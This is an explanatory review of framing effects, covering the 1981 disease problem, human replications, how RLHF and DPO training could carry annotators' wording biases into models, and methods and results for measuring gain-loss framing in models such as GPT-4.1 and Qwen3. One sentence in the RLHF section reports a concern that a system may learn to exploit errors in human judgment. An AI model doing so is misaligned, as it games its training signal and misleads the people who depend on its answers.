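# Framing effects in large language models and in human preference-annotation data

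## The disease problem and how models learn from human judgments

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early 1980s. In the last few years, researchers have also looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. People now ask these models for advice on medicine and money, where a risk can usually be described in two ways. Companies also train the models partly on the judgments of human raters, whose own choices may shift with the wording.

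Most of this research goes back to a single problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 students saw the outcomes described as lives saved, and a separate group of 155 saw them described as lives lost.

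| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Program A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | Program B: 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does (28%) |
| Loss | Program C: 400 people will die (22%) | Program D: 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths (78%) |

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the wording presents the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as either gains or losses. A simple measure of the effect is the framing gap, the percentage of people choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage choosing it under loss wording. In the disease problem, the gap was 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points.

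Programs A and C are the same program, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. B and D are likewise the same gamble. All four have the same expected number of survivors:

- A: 200
- B: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200
- C: 600 − 400 = 200
- D: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200

The equal averages do not by themselves make anyone's answer irrational. As Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out, the standard theory of rational choice lets a person prefer A to B, because she may put a higher value on the first lives saved than on later ones and so prefer certainty. The theory does not let the same person prefer D to C. It attaches value to outcomes, and the outcomes have not changed. Each student saw only one version, so the inconsistency lies between the groups and nobody contradicted himself on paper. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal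 among university faculty and physicians. (Some researchers dispute whether the two wordings really carry the same information, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated.)

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose under risk. In this theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a neutral reference point, and the wording changes that point. Readers told how many people will be "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each life saved as a gain, while those told how many will "die" tend to start from 600 people alive and count each death as a loss. The value function is concave for gains, so each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and convex for losses, so each further death hurts a little less.

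As an illustration, suppose that the value of a gain and the harm of a loss both grow with the square root of the number of lives. The sure gain is then worth √200, about 14.1, and the gamble one third of √600, about 8.2, so the sure option is better. For losses, the harm is √400 = 20 for the sure option and two thirds of √600, about 16.3, for the gamble, so the gamble is better. Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, but this does not affect the choice here, because doubling both loss figures still leaves the gamble ahead. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which strengthens both preferences by making a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss harder to accept.

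The reflection effect is related to framing and easy to confuse with it. In the same article, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The same people also chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and only 13% took the sure loss. This is a reflection effect because the payoffs themselves changed from gains to losses. A person can avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses without giving two answers to the same question. An experiment that offers a model gains in one prompt and losses in another tests for the reflection effect and provides little evidence about the effect of wording.

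### Risky choices, attributes and goals

In 1998, Levin and colleagues divided framing tasks into risky-choice, attribute and goal framing. Researchers still use this classification, and Kühberger follows it. Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively. For example, people tend to rate ground beef higher when it is labeled 80% lean than when it is labeled 20% fat. Rating the beef involves no gamble, so prospect theory cannot explain the difference. The usual explanation is that a positive label brings positive associations to mind. Goal framing describes either what a person gains by acting or what they lose by not acting. A leaflet on cancer screening, for instance, can state that attending allows early detection or that not attending risks missing a tumor.

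Kühberger finds strong and consistent evidence for risky-choice framing, thinner but mostly positive evidence for attribute framing, and weak evidence for goal framing. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about goal framing. They usually report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, pooled 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and obtained 0.44 for risky choices, 0.26 for attributes and 0.44 for goals. Later work that Kühberger reviews found that the persuasive effect of gain or loss messages was only about 0.10. For attributes, he could find only one relevant meta-analysis, on food, in which framing had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) and almost none on their intentions (0.05). This difference matters for any test of a language model, because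 a model's rating of an option and its choice between options may not respond to wording in the same way.

### The size of the effect in people

Fifty points is an unusually large gap. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, covered more than 100 framing studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31. Twenty years later, he and Steiger repeated and extended it, correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only significant results. Such corrections normally shrink an effect, but the corrected average was 0.52, which Kühberger takes as a sign that the literature has no publication bias. The Many Labs project, which reran classic experiments in 36 samples and counted every result, found 0.60 for the disease problem.

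The largest replication, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), analyzed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, recruited through social media between March and May 2020. Participants imagined the disease striking their own country. The effect was *d* = 0.69, a little larger than in Many Labs. Rachev and colleagues had predicted an increase on the theory that anxiety makes people more sensitive to context, and participants who reported more stress did show a slightly larger effect. The size of the effect also varied between countries.

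They estimated the effect in log-odds. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative, so an even split gives zero. Moving from loss to gain wording raised the log-odds of the sure option by 1.24, making the odds about three and a half times as high. The 1981 percentages give a rise of 2.21, or odds about nine times as high.

The results are much the same in percentages. Kühberger summarizes a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 experiments close to the disease problem, in which 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied what was at risk, how much of it, the probabilities, the order and the layout, and still found an average gap of about 26 points. *Online panels in social science research* tested people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small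 paid online tasks. There, 73.7% chose the first-listed response (the sure option in the standard version) in the gain frame and 41.0% in the loss frame, a gap of about 33 points. A gap of 20 to 35 points is therefore a fair description of the ordinary human effect, though the size depends on the design. Steiger and Kühberger's estimates for different versions of the task ranged from *d* = 0.16 to 0.91. A model with a gap of 40 points would show a smaller effect than the 1981 students but a larger one than nearly all the groups tested since.

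Who is susceptible is less clear. Some experiments found a smaller effect when people had to deliberate, but Kühberger reports no consistent link with thinking style, and skill with numbers makes little difference. Knowing the problem may reduce the effect somewhat. In the pandemic survey, people who recognized the problem showed a smaller effect than those who did not, but on Mechanical Turk the effect was no different for the workers, about a quarter of the total, who said they had seen it before.

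### How developers make a language model

Developers first train a model to predict text. They assemble a corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Given a passage from the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to give the actual next token a higher probability. After many repetitions, the result is a base model, which only continues text plausibly. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, since the corpus also contains lists of questions.

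All later training is called post-training. It commonly starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. People, or sometimes other models, write example requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers. The method is the same as before, but it uses much less text, chosen more carefully.

Developers usually collect comparisons next. An annotator, someone the developer pays or recruits to rate or compare outputs, reads a request and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations because the annotator need not be able to do the task well.

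Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, which gives each answer a score so that the answers annotators preferred score higher. The link between scores and choices is commonly the Bradley-Terry model. If *x* is the request, *y*₁ and *y*₂ the two answers and *r* the score, it puts the probability that the annotator prefers *y*₁ at

P(*y*₁ over *y*₂ | *x*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

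which is the same as assuming that the log-odds of preferring *y*₁ equal the difference between the two scores. If annotators choose *y*₁ three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, about 1.1. If they split evenly, it is zero. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Nor does the formula have a term for the reason behind a choice: an annotator's liking for what an answer recommends and her liking for how it is phrased go into the same number.

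In the next step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, weighted by the KL coefficient τ, keeps the model close to its starting point so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well. The whole procedure, from comparisons to finished model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, only human feedback defines the goal, so if the feedback contains a systematic error, the procedure has no independent definition of the goal to check it against. The survey also reports a concern that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgment.

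Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more probable, and the rejected answer less probable, than under the starting model. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on labels from the same annotators.

Many recent models go through a further stage of training for reasoning, in which the model works through problems at length before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. The problems often come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer without asking a person. Researchers call a model trained this way a reasoning model, to distinguish it from a conversational model, which is trained to answer directly. Developers combine and repeat these stages in different ways, and rarely publish the full procedure.

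### Two ways in for human framing

Models can pick up framing effects from their training text. People wrote nearly all of it, and if they reason more cautiously when they write about lives saved than about lives lost, a model that predicts their text well will tend to do the same. The training text may also include the disease problem itself, in textbooks and articles that print the majority answers alongside the question. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) raise this possibility for well-known problems and add that they could not test whether any model had seen their own scenarios. Repeating the published answer to a famous question is evidence of memorization, so researchers need a new problem to test whether a model would treat an unfamiliar decision the same way.

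Framing effects could also enter a model through the preference labels used to train it. An annotator who is swayed by wording might prefer the answer that recommends the sure option when the request is worded in terms of lives saved, and the answer that recommends the gamble when it is worded in terms of deaths. A reward model trained on her choices could then learn to score the same advice differently depending on how the request is worded. Each step is plausible, but no published study appears to have traced a gain-loss framing effect from annotators' labels into a trained model.

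The two sources should be distinguishable. A framing effect that comes from the corpus should already be present in the base model, before training on human comparisons. If the labels add to it, the effect should grow when the developer trains the model on those comparisons. It should grow less, or not at all, when the developer trains the same base model on comparisons with the influence of wording removed.

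## What counts as the same question, and how a framing effect is measured

To find out where a framing effect enters a model, researchers need two prompts that ask the same question in different words. Two descriptions are equivalent if each implies the other, given the other information in the problem. In the disease problem, "exactly 200 people will be saved" and "exactly 400 people will die" are equivalent only because exactly 600 people are at risk and everyone who is not saved dies.

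Probabilities can also be reworded without changing the question. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on decisions with, for example, an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". Exactly one of the two outcomes must happen, so each phrase implies the other. "A 20% chance of losing your savings" would not be equivalent, because a venture can fail without you losing your savings. Two annotators checked all 240 scenarios for such differences, and the team rewrote any pair in which one wording made the outcome sound more severe.

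The claim that framing effects are irrational depends on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of an option should lead to the same choice. Critics mostly accept the principle but dispute whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent.

### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) describes an experiment he published in 2014, which used a hypothetical scenario with 600 people at risk in a war-torn region. After choosing an option, participants said what they had taken "200" or "400" to mean. Sixty-four percent answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most".

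If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, the first program saves 200 or more people and the second saves 200 or fewer. The first is then better, so someone can prefer it to the gamble, and prefer the gamble to the second program, without contradicting herself. Mandel found a framing effect only among participants who read the numbers as minimums. When he spelled out both halves of the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share of participants who read the number as "at least" fell to 24%, and the wording no longer affected choices.

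If Mandel is right, most participants answered two different questions, so the charge of irrationality fails for them. *Rationalising Framing Effects* adds that the "at least" reading justifies the choice only if the number actually means "at least" in that sentence. A person who misreads the sentence may choose sensibly given her reading, but she has still made a mistake.

Other researchers doubt that the reading explains much of the effect. In another of Mandel's experiments, adding the word "exactly" cut the framing gap from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with "exactly" in the wording. They also report results from a colleague's yearly class exercise that uses "exactly", in which 63% of students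 recently chose the sure option under gain wording and 25% under loss wording.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied to Mandel in 2016 using fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce the options to a rough gist. In the gain version, the choice becomes "some people will be saved" against "some will be saved or none will", which favors the sure option. Making the number exact does not change this gist. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports that Chick and colleagues trained participants to fill in the half of each option that the text leaves out. DeKay also reviews experiments, including theirs, that deleted parts of the gamble. The framing effect typically disappeared when the text omitted the outcome in which nobody is saved or nobody dies, and grew when the text gave only that outcome. This fits fuzzy-trace theory,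 but DeKay shows that a version of the "at least" account makes much the same predictions, so these results do not decide between the two.

His own experiment, with 1,697 American adults, is more informative. With the standard incomplete descriptions, the share choosing the gamble differed by about 24 points between gain and loss wording. When both options were described completely, 25.0% chose the gamble under gain wording and 34.9% under loss wording, a gap of about 10 points. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants in those conditions. These figures suggest that incomplete wording accounts for more than half of the usual gap. Ambiguity may also contribute to the remaining 10 points, since a quarter of Mandel's participants still read the numbers as "at least" when the descriptions were complete.

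The dispute matters for language models because many tests use the 1981 wording or similar wording. A model that answers the two versions differently has responded to the wording, but it may also have read "200" as "at least 200". Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge a similar weakness in their own outbreak scenario, where one version gives only the number saved and the other only the number who die. A tester who wants to show that a model is inconsistent should give both numbers in each version and expect a smaller gap between the answers.

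### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give the reader different information, because the reader can infer something from the speaker's choice between them. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames information-equivalent when that choice supports no inference relevant to the decision. They argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only if the frames are also information-equivalent.

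Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the view that labelling ground beef "75% lean", for example, suggests that beef is usually less lean, while "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty. On this view, a shopper who rates the "lean" beef higher may be using a real clue about how it compares with other beef. Under the older explanation, that "lean" simply has pleasant associations, the same rating is a bias.

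This defense is weaker in an experiment, where the researcher assigns the wording at random and the choice of words reveals nothing. But participants usually don't know that, and may still draw inferences from the wording because doing so serves them well elsewhere. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* similarly argues that violating a rational norm in a contrived experiment does not establish that a person will decide badly in ordinary life. The defense is harder to apply to the disease problem than to the beef example, because the disease problem presents its figures as exact scientific estimates, and it is not obvious what else a reader could infer about the programs from "saved" rather than "die".

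With a language model, the speaker is usually the user. Someone who writes about a 20% chance of not succeeding may be worried about failure, and a good adviser might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that different advice can be justified when the user has not stated her preferences. But two users who face the same odds and want the same thing may phrase the question differently by accident, and giving them different advice is hard to defend. Whether wording changes a model's answer is therefore separate from whether the change is a mistake. In annotation data, it is already difficult to tell whether wording had an effect, because two requests are often only roughly equivalent.

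### Reversed payoffs, reversed options and paraphrases

Some studies of models use the word "framing" for a change in the payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models three pairs of money prospects, each in a gain and a loss version. In one pair, the gain version offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or $3,500 for certain, and the loss version changed both amounts to losses. A person who receives $3,500 ends up $7,000 richer than one who loses it, so the two versions are different questions, and comparing the answers tests for the reflection effect.

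The same loss can be turned into a true framing test by giving the reader $5,000 at the start:

- Gain wording: keep $1,500 for certain, or take a 20% chance of keeping all $5,000 and an 80% chance of keeping nothing.
- Loss wording: lose $3,500 for certain, or take an 80% chance of losing all $5,000 and a 20% chance of losing nothing.

Either way, the sure option leaves her with $1,500 and the gamble gives her a one-in-five chance of $5,000.

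Ge and colleagues summarize their results with a measure of "frame consistency". If *p*(gain) and *p*(loss) are the proportions of answers choosing a given option in the two versions, it is

1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

A model that always maximizes its average payoff takes the gamble in the gain version, where it is worth $4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the loss version. With the gamble as the given option, *p*(gain) = 1 and *p*(loss) = 0, and the model gets the maximum score of 1. But a person who shows the classic reflection effect, taking the sure gain and then gambling on the loss, also scores 1, because both terms inside the bars are zero. Someone who gambles both times scores 0. A high score means that choices reverse when the payoffs reverse. It does not show how a model would respond to two wordings of the same payoffs.

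The order of the options can also produce what looks like a framing effect. Suppose a model answers "A" whatever the question. If the tester lists the sure option as A under gain wording and as B under loss wording, the framing gap will be 100 points even though the wording had no effect. If the sure option is always A, the gap will be zero. Testers therefore need to run both orders in both frames. Ge and colleagues measure the effect of order directly. For each question, they take the difference between the highest and lowest proportion choosing the same option across the two orders. They then average these differences over all questions and subtract the result from 1. A model that chooses the sure option 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second would score 0.7 on that question.

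Models also react to changes that have nothing to do with gains or losses. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on survey questions. As a control, they added typing errors or shuffled letters within words, which earlier research had found not to affect people's answers. Every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of these changes. If a model's answers change when a word is misspelled, a difference between its answers to "saved" and "die" wordings may reflect the same general sensitivity to changes in the text, rather than a response to gains and losses.

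Paraphrases within each frame are the natural control. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of their four scenarios, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording. When the models had no additional information, the gap between frames varied across versions by 7 points for the steadiest model and 50 for the least steady. Testing the least steady model with only one wording per frame could have led to almost any conclusion about it.

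### Five measures

Let *g* be the proportion choosing the sure option under gain wording and *h* the proportion under loss wording. The framing gap is

100 × (*g* − *h*)

In the 1981 data, *g* = 0.72 and *h* = 0.22, so the gap is 50 points. A negative gap means the wording had the opposite of the usual effect.

The difference in log-odds is

ln[*g* / (1 − *g*)] − ln[*h* / (1 − *h*)]

For 1981, the log-odds of the sure option are ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 under gain wording and ln(0.22/0.78) ≈ −1.27 under loss wording, a difference of 2.21. The percentage-point gap and the log-odds difference can disagree sharply when choices are nearly unanimous. A model that chooses the sure option 99% of the time under gain wording and 90% under loss wording has a gap of only 9 points, but a log-odds difference of 2.40, larger than that of the 1981 students. The measures also disagreed when Chandramouli and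 Gernand let Gemini 2.5 Flash read four cards of further information. Its gap over all versions of the scenarios fell from 30 points to 8, while the estimated effect in log-odds stayed at 2.1. Whether a model's effect seems larger than the human one can therefore depend on the scale used.

Log-odds are also undefined if a model gives the same answer every time, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count. A model that chooses the sure option in all 30 runs then has log-odds of ln(30.5/0.5) ≈ 4.1, and one that chooses it in all 100 runs has 5.3. Much of that value comes from the number of runs, so a large log-odds effect is suspect when a proportion is at or near 0% or 100%.

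The other measures suit advice, where a model may answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". For *N* matched pairs of prompts, let *a*ᵢ be the answer to the gain version of pair *i* and *b*ᵢ the answer to the loss version. Zhang and colleagues define

- Rate of changed answers = (number of pairs in which *a*ᵢ ≠ *b*ᵢ) / *N*
- Rate of direct reversals = (number of pairs in which one answer is "yes" and the other "no") / *N*

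The rate of changed answers can be much higher than the rate of reversals. In 6,644 comparisons, the answer changed in 32.41% but reversed in only 0.63%, because nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". A study that counted only reversals would have missed nearly all of these changes. The rate of changed answers, however, does not measure their direction. If wording moves a model toward the sure option in 20 out of 100 scenarios and away from it in another 20, 40% of the answers change but the framing gap is zero.

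Chance also changes answers. A model that picks the sure option half the time in either frame will answer the two frames differently in about half of all pairs, even with no framing effect. Testers therefore ask the same question in the same words several times and use the disagreement among those answers as a noise floor. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models and 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. Repeated answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed in 34.32%, a difference too large for chance alone to explain.

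When there are two options, two independent answers disagree with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*) if both come from the gain version, 2*h*(1 − *h*) if both come from the loss version, and *g*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *g*) if they come from different versions. The average of the first two is the noise floor, and subtracting it from the third leaves (*g* − *h*)², the square of the framing gap. A gap of 50 points adds 25 points of disagreement to the noise floor, but a gap of 10 points adds only one. When a model's answers vary a lot from run to run, a modest framing effect can easily go undetected in the rate of changed answers, even though the gap would reveal it.

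The last measure is the normalized treatment-minus-control score:

(average answer in the treatment version − average answer in the control version) / largest possible difference

The normalized score runs from −1 to 1 and allows comparison between questions with different scales. Tjuatja and colleagues use the difference without normalizing it. They take 50 answers to the original question and 50 to the altered one, and count how many more times the relevant option is chosen in the altered version. A rise of 10 answers would be a normalized score of 0.2. The denominator is worth checking before comparing scores between studies. Suppose average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 are 2 in the treatment version and 1 in the control. Dividing the difference by the scale's range of 6 gives a score of about 0.17, while dividing it by the larger rating gives 0.5.

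Framing tests also have no obvious control wording. Zhang and colleagues included a "neutral" wording, but it still gave the probability of the good outcome, so they treated comparisons with it as secondary. In most framing studies, "treatment minus control" means one frame minus the other.

### Choosing the scenarios

Every topic needs to appear in both frames. In Chandramouli and Gernand's original four scenarios, a disease outbreak and a reserve fund appeared only as gains, and a storm and a wildfire only as losses, so any difference between the frames could have come from the topics. They therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario in the opposite wording. On the original scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had gaps of at most 2 points once they had read at least two information cards. On the mirrored ones, after two cards, the gaps were 22 and 29 points. Nearly all of the difference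 came from the outbreak worded as 400 certain deaths, which the original set did not contain. The original scenarios alone would have suggested that extra information eliminated the framing effect in both models.

The outbreak scenario is also the closest to the 1981 problem. The models may have recognized it from their training text or reacted to the mention of deaths, but Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which. Memorization would not necessarily enlarge the gap, because a model might recognize a well-known trick and give the consistent answer that textbooks recommend instead of repeating the published majority answers.

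Changing the numbers, as Ge and colleagues did with classic gambling problems, prevents exact recall but leaves the structure recognizable. Zhang and colleagues instead built new scenarios in health, finance, careers and law. GPT-5 drafted 288 candidates, and the researchers selected and revised 240. GPT-5 was also one of the seven models they tested, so the scenarios may have been less novel to it than to the others. Testers who include the disease problem for comparison with people should report those results separately from results on the new material.

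### Why 100 answers are not 100 people

When 72 out of 100 people choose the sure option, each has made a separate decision, and the sample is evidence about the population it came from. When a model chooses that option in 72 out of 100 runs, the result estimates how often that one model gives that answer to that one prompt. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they provide no evidence about other prompts or other models.

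Suppose a model's true framing gap varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. With four scenarios, the standard error of the average gap cannot fall below 20/√4 = 10 points, however many times the tester runs each prompt. With 240 scenarios, the minimum is about 1.3 points. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that their confidence intervals mainly reflect variation between repeated runs and do not cover new scenarios. Zhang and colleagues instead resampled whole scenarios, keeping all the answers to each one together, so their intervals reflect how much the effect varies between scenarios.

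A model's percentages also depend on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has assigned to it. Lower temperatures favor the likelier tokens, and at zero the model in principle always picks the likeliest. For a model that answers with a single letter, the log-odds of the answer are divided by the temperature. Suppose a model matches the 1981 students exactly at temperature 1, choosing the sure option 72% of the time under one framing and 22% under the other. With the same prompts at 0.5, the figures become 87% and 7%, a gap of about 80 points instead of 50, and at zero they become 100% and 0%. A group of students has no such setting, so saying that a model's framing gap is twice the human one means little unless the tester also gives the temperature.

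## Gain and loss wording in models' choices and advice

### The first tests, 2022 and 2023

Researchers first looked for framing effects in GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave it versions of the disease problem that varied the number of people at risk and the gamble's probability of success. At the original probability of one third, GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. At higher probabilities, it consistently chose the gamble under both wordings, so the effect disappeared. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people might do the same, because a gamble that will probably succeed is closer to a certain outcome.

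A few months later, Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested the model on pairs of gambles from Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory. They ran it at a temperature of zero and compared the probabilities it assigned to the options. They found three of the six human biases they looked for, including what they call a framing effect, in which preferences depended on whether a choice was "presented in terms of gains or losses". That description also fits the reflection effect, and several of Kahneman and Tversky's original pairs change the payoffs themselves, so the result may not be an effect of wording. Chandramouli and Gernand cite it as a framing effect on classic vignettes, but none of the 12 vignettes that Binz and Schulz used was a framing problem.

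Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the disease problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and to both again in August along with GPT-4. In its first test, each chatbot chose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. ChatGPT-3.5 did the same in August, but Bard then chose the sure option under both wordings. GPT-4 switched between options even though it correctly calculated that they had the same average outcome under each wording. Its stated reason for choosing the gamble was the chance that nobody would die.

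These results are weak evidence because Talboy and Fuller recorded only one answer per wording in each session. A chatbot that answered at random would show the human pattern a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2), so Bard's change between March and August could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for four human-like patterns in five pairs of answers, but one of the four is doubtful. In March, Bard's answer to the loss version picked the gamble and then gave reasons for picking the sure option. The loss version referred back to "Programs A and B", which suggests that the chatbots could see their earlier answers, whereas the students in 1981 saw only one version each.

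Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, tested attribute framing. They asked ChatGPT how a hypothetical doctor would rate a medicine from 1 to 7 after a trial with 100 patients. ChatGPT answered 5 in all 11 runs when the prompt mentioned the 70 patients who improved, and 4 in all 11 runs when it mentioned the 30 who did not. People's average ratings were 5.2 and 4.6, respectively. The test involved no gambles, so it provides no evidence about risky choices.

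Suri and colleagues avoided the disease problem because the training text probably contains it and because developers may correct a model's answers to famous problems. They had seen an apparent example of such a correction. ChatGPT kept answering another classic problem incorrectly until the day after Suri described the error in a widely read social media post. A consistent answer to the disease problem, like Bard's in August, may therefore reflect a correction to that one problem.

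### Six models without extra information

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand published the most detailed test of risky choices, with 11,519 choices from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six models answered without a reasoning stage, which Chandramouli and Gernand switched off in Gemini.

Their four scenarios put 600 people (outbreak), $600,000 (fund), 600 pieces of city equipment (storm) or 600 hectares of forest (wildfire) at risk. The sure option always saves one third, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options save 200 on average. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the chance is unknown but described as "plausibly between 10% and 50%". At the midpoint of 30%, the gamble saves slightly less on average than the sure option (180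 hectares against 200 in the wildfire scenario).

Extra information came on cards, which a model could choose to read before deciding. Each model answered every version 30 times for each number of cards, at a temperature of 1 and with the two options in random order. The main comparison uses each topic once under each wording. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points for each number of cards.

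| Model | Chose sure option with no cards (gain / loss) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

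With no cards, every model chose the sure option more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people usually do. The gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. The models differed mainly under loss wording, where they chose the sure option between 5% and 70% of the time. Under gain wording, all of them chose it at least 83% of the time.

The gaps do not depend on the disease story alone. When Chandramouli and Gernand analyzed the original scenarios and their mirrored versions separately, every model had a no-card gap of at least 23 points in both halves. But all four scenarios have the same structure, and a model might respond differently to other stakes or odds.

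### What happened when the models could read more

People making real decisions can usually get more than two sentences of information about each option, so Chandramouli and Gernand offered seven cards for each scenario, headed Cost, Benefits, Timing, Reliability, Worst case, Side effects and Who is affected. Each card had one line about the sure option and one about the gamble. The model saw the headings, picked cards to read, up to a limit of two, three or four, and then chose between the options. Models nearly always picked as many cards as they could.

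In every model the gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen3's gap fell from 69 points to 2, while Gemini's fell from 27 to 17. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard.

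The count depends on how the scenarios are weighted. Under the original plan, which pools all versions, including the paraphrases, six of the 18 combinations meet the standard. Only the original scenarios have paraphrases, so pooling gives them three times the weight of the mirrored ones. Pooling therefore gives little weight to the outbreak described as 400 certain deaths, which accounted for most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

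The framing effect dropped between zero and two cards, but part of that drop could come from a change in format rather than from the added information. With no cards, the model read the scenario and answered at once. With cards, it first replied with a list of headings and then answered in a second turn.

The cards also favored the sure option. In the outbreak scenario, the gamble takes about two weeks longer to work and has unknown side effects if used on all 600 people. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the Worst case card describes the failure of the gamble as "Likely". Only the Benefits card gives a reason to gamble. Under gain wording, the models already chose the sure option almost every time, so the cards could hardly raise that rate. Under loss wording, the models often gambled, and the cards would push them back toward the sure option. The gap between the two wordings would then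 shrink even if the models were as sensitive to the wording as before.

The format was the same for two, three and four cards, so comparisons among those limits are cleaner. From two to four cards, the gap shrank by between 7 and 13 points in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. A bias in the cards cannot easily explain the two increases. The extra cards mostly contained reasons to choose the sure option, yet under loss wording both models chose it less often, with GPT-4o-mini's rate falling from 60% to 34%.

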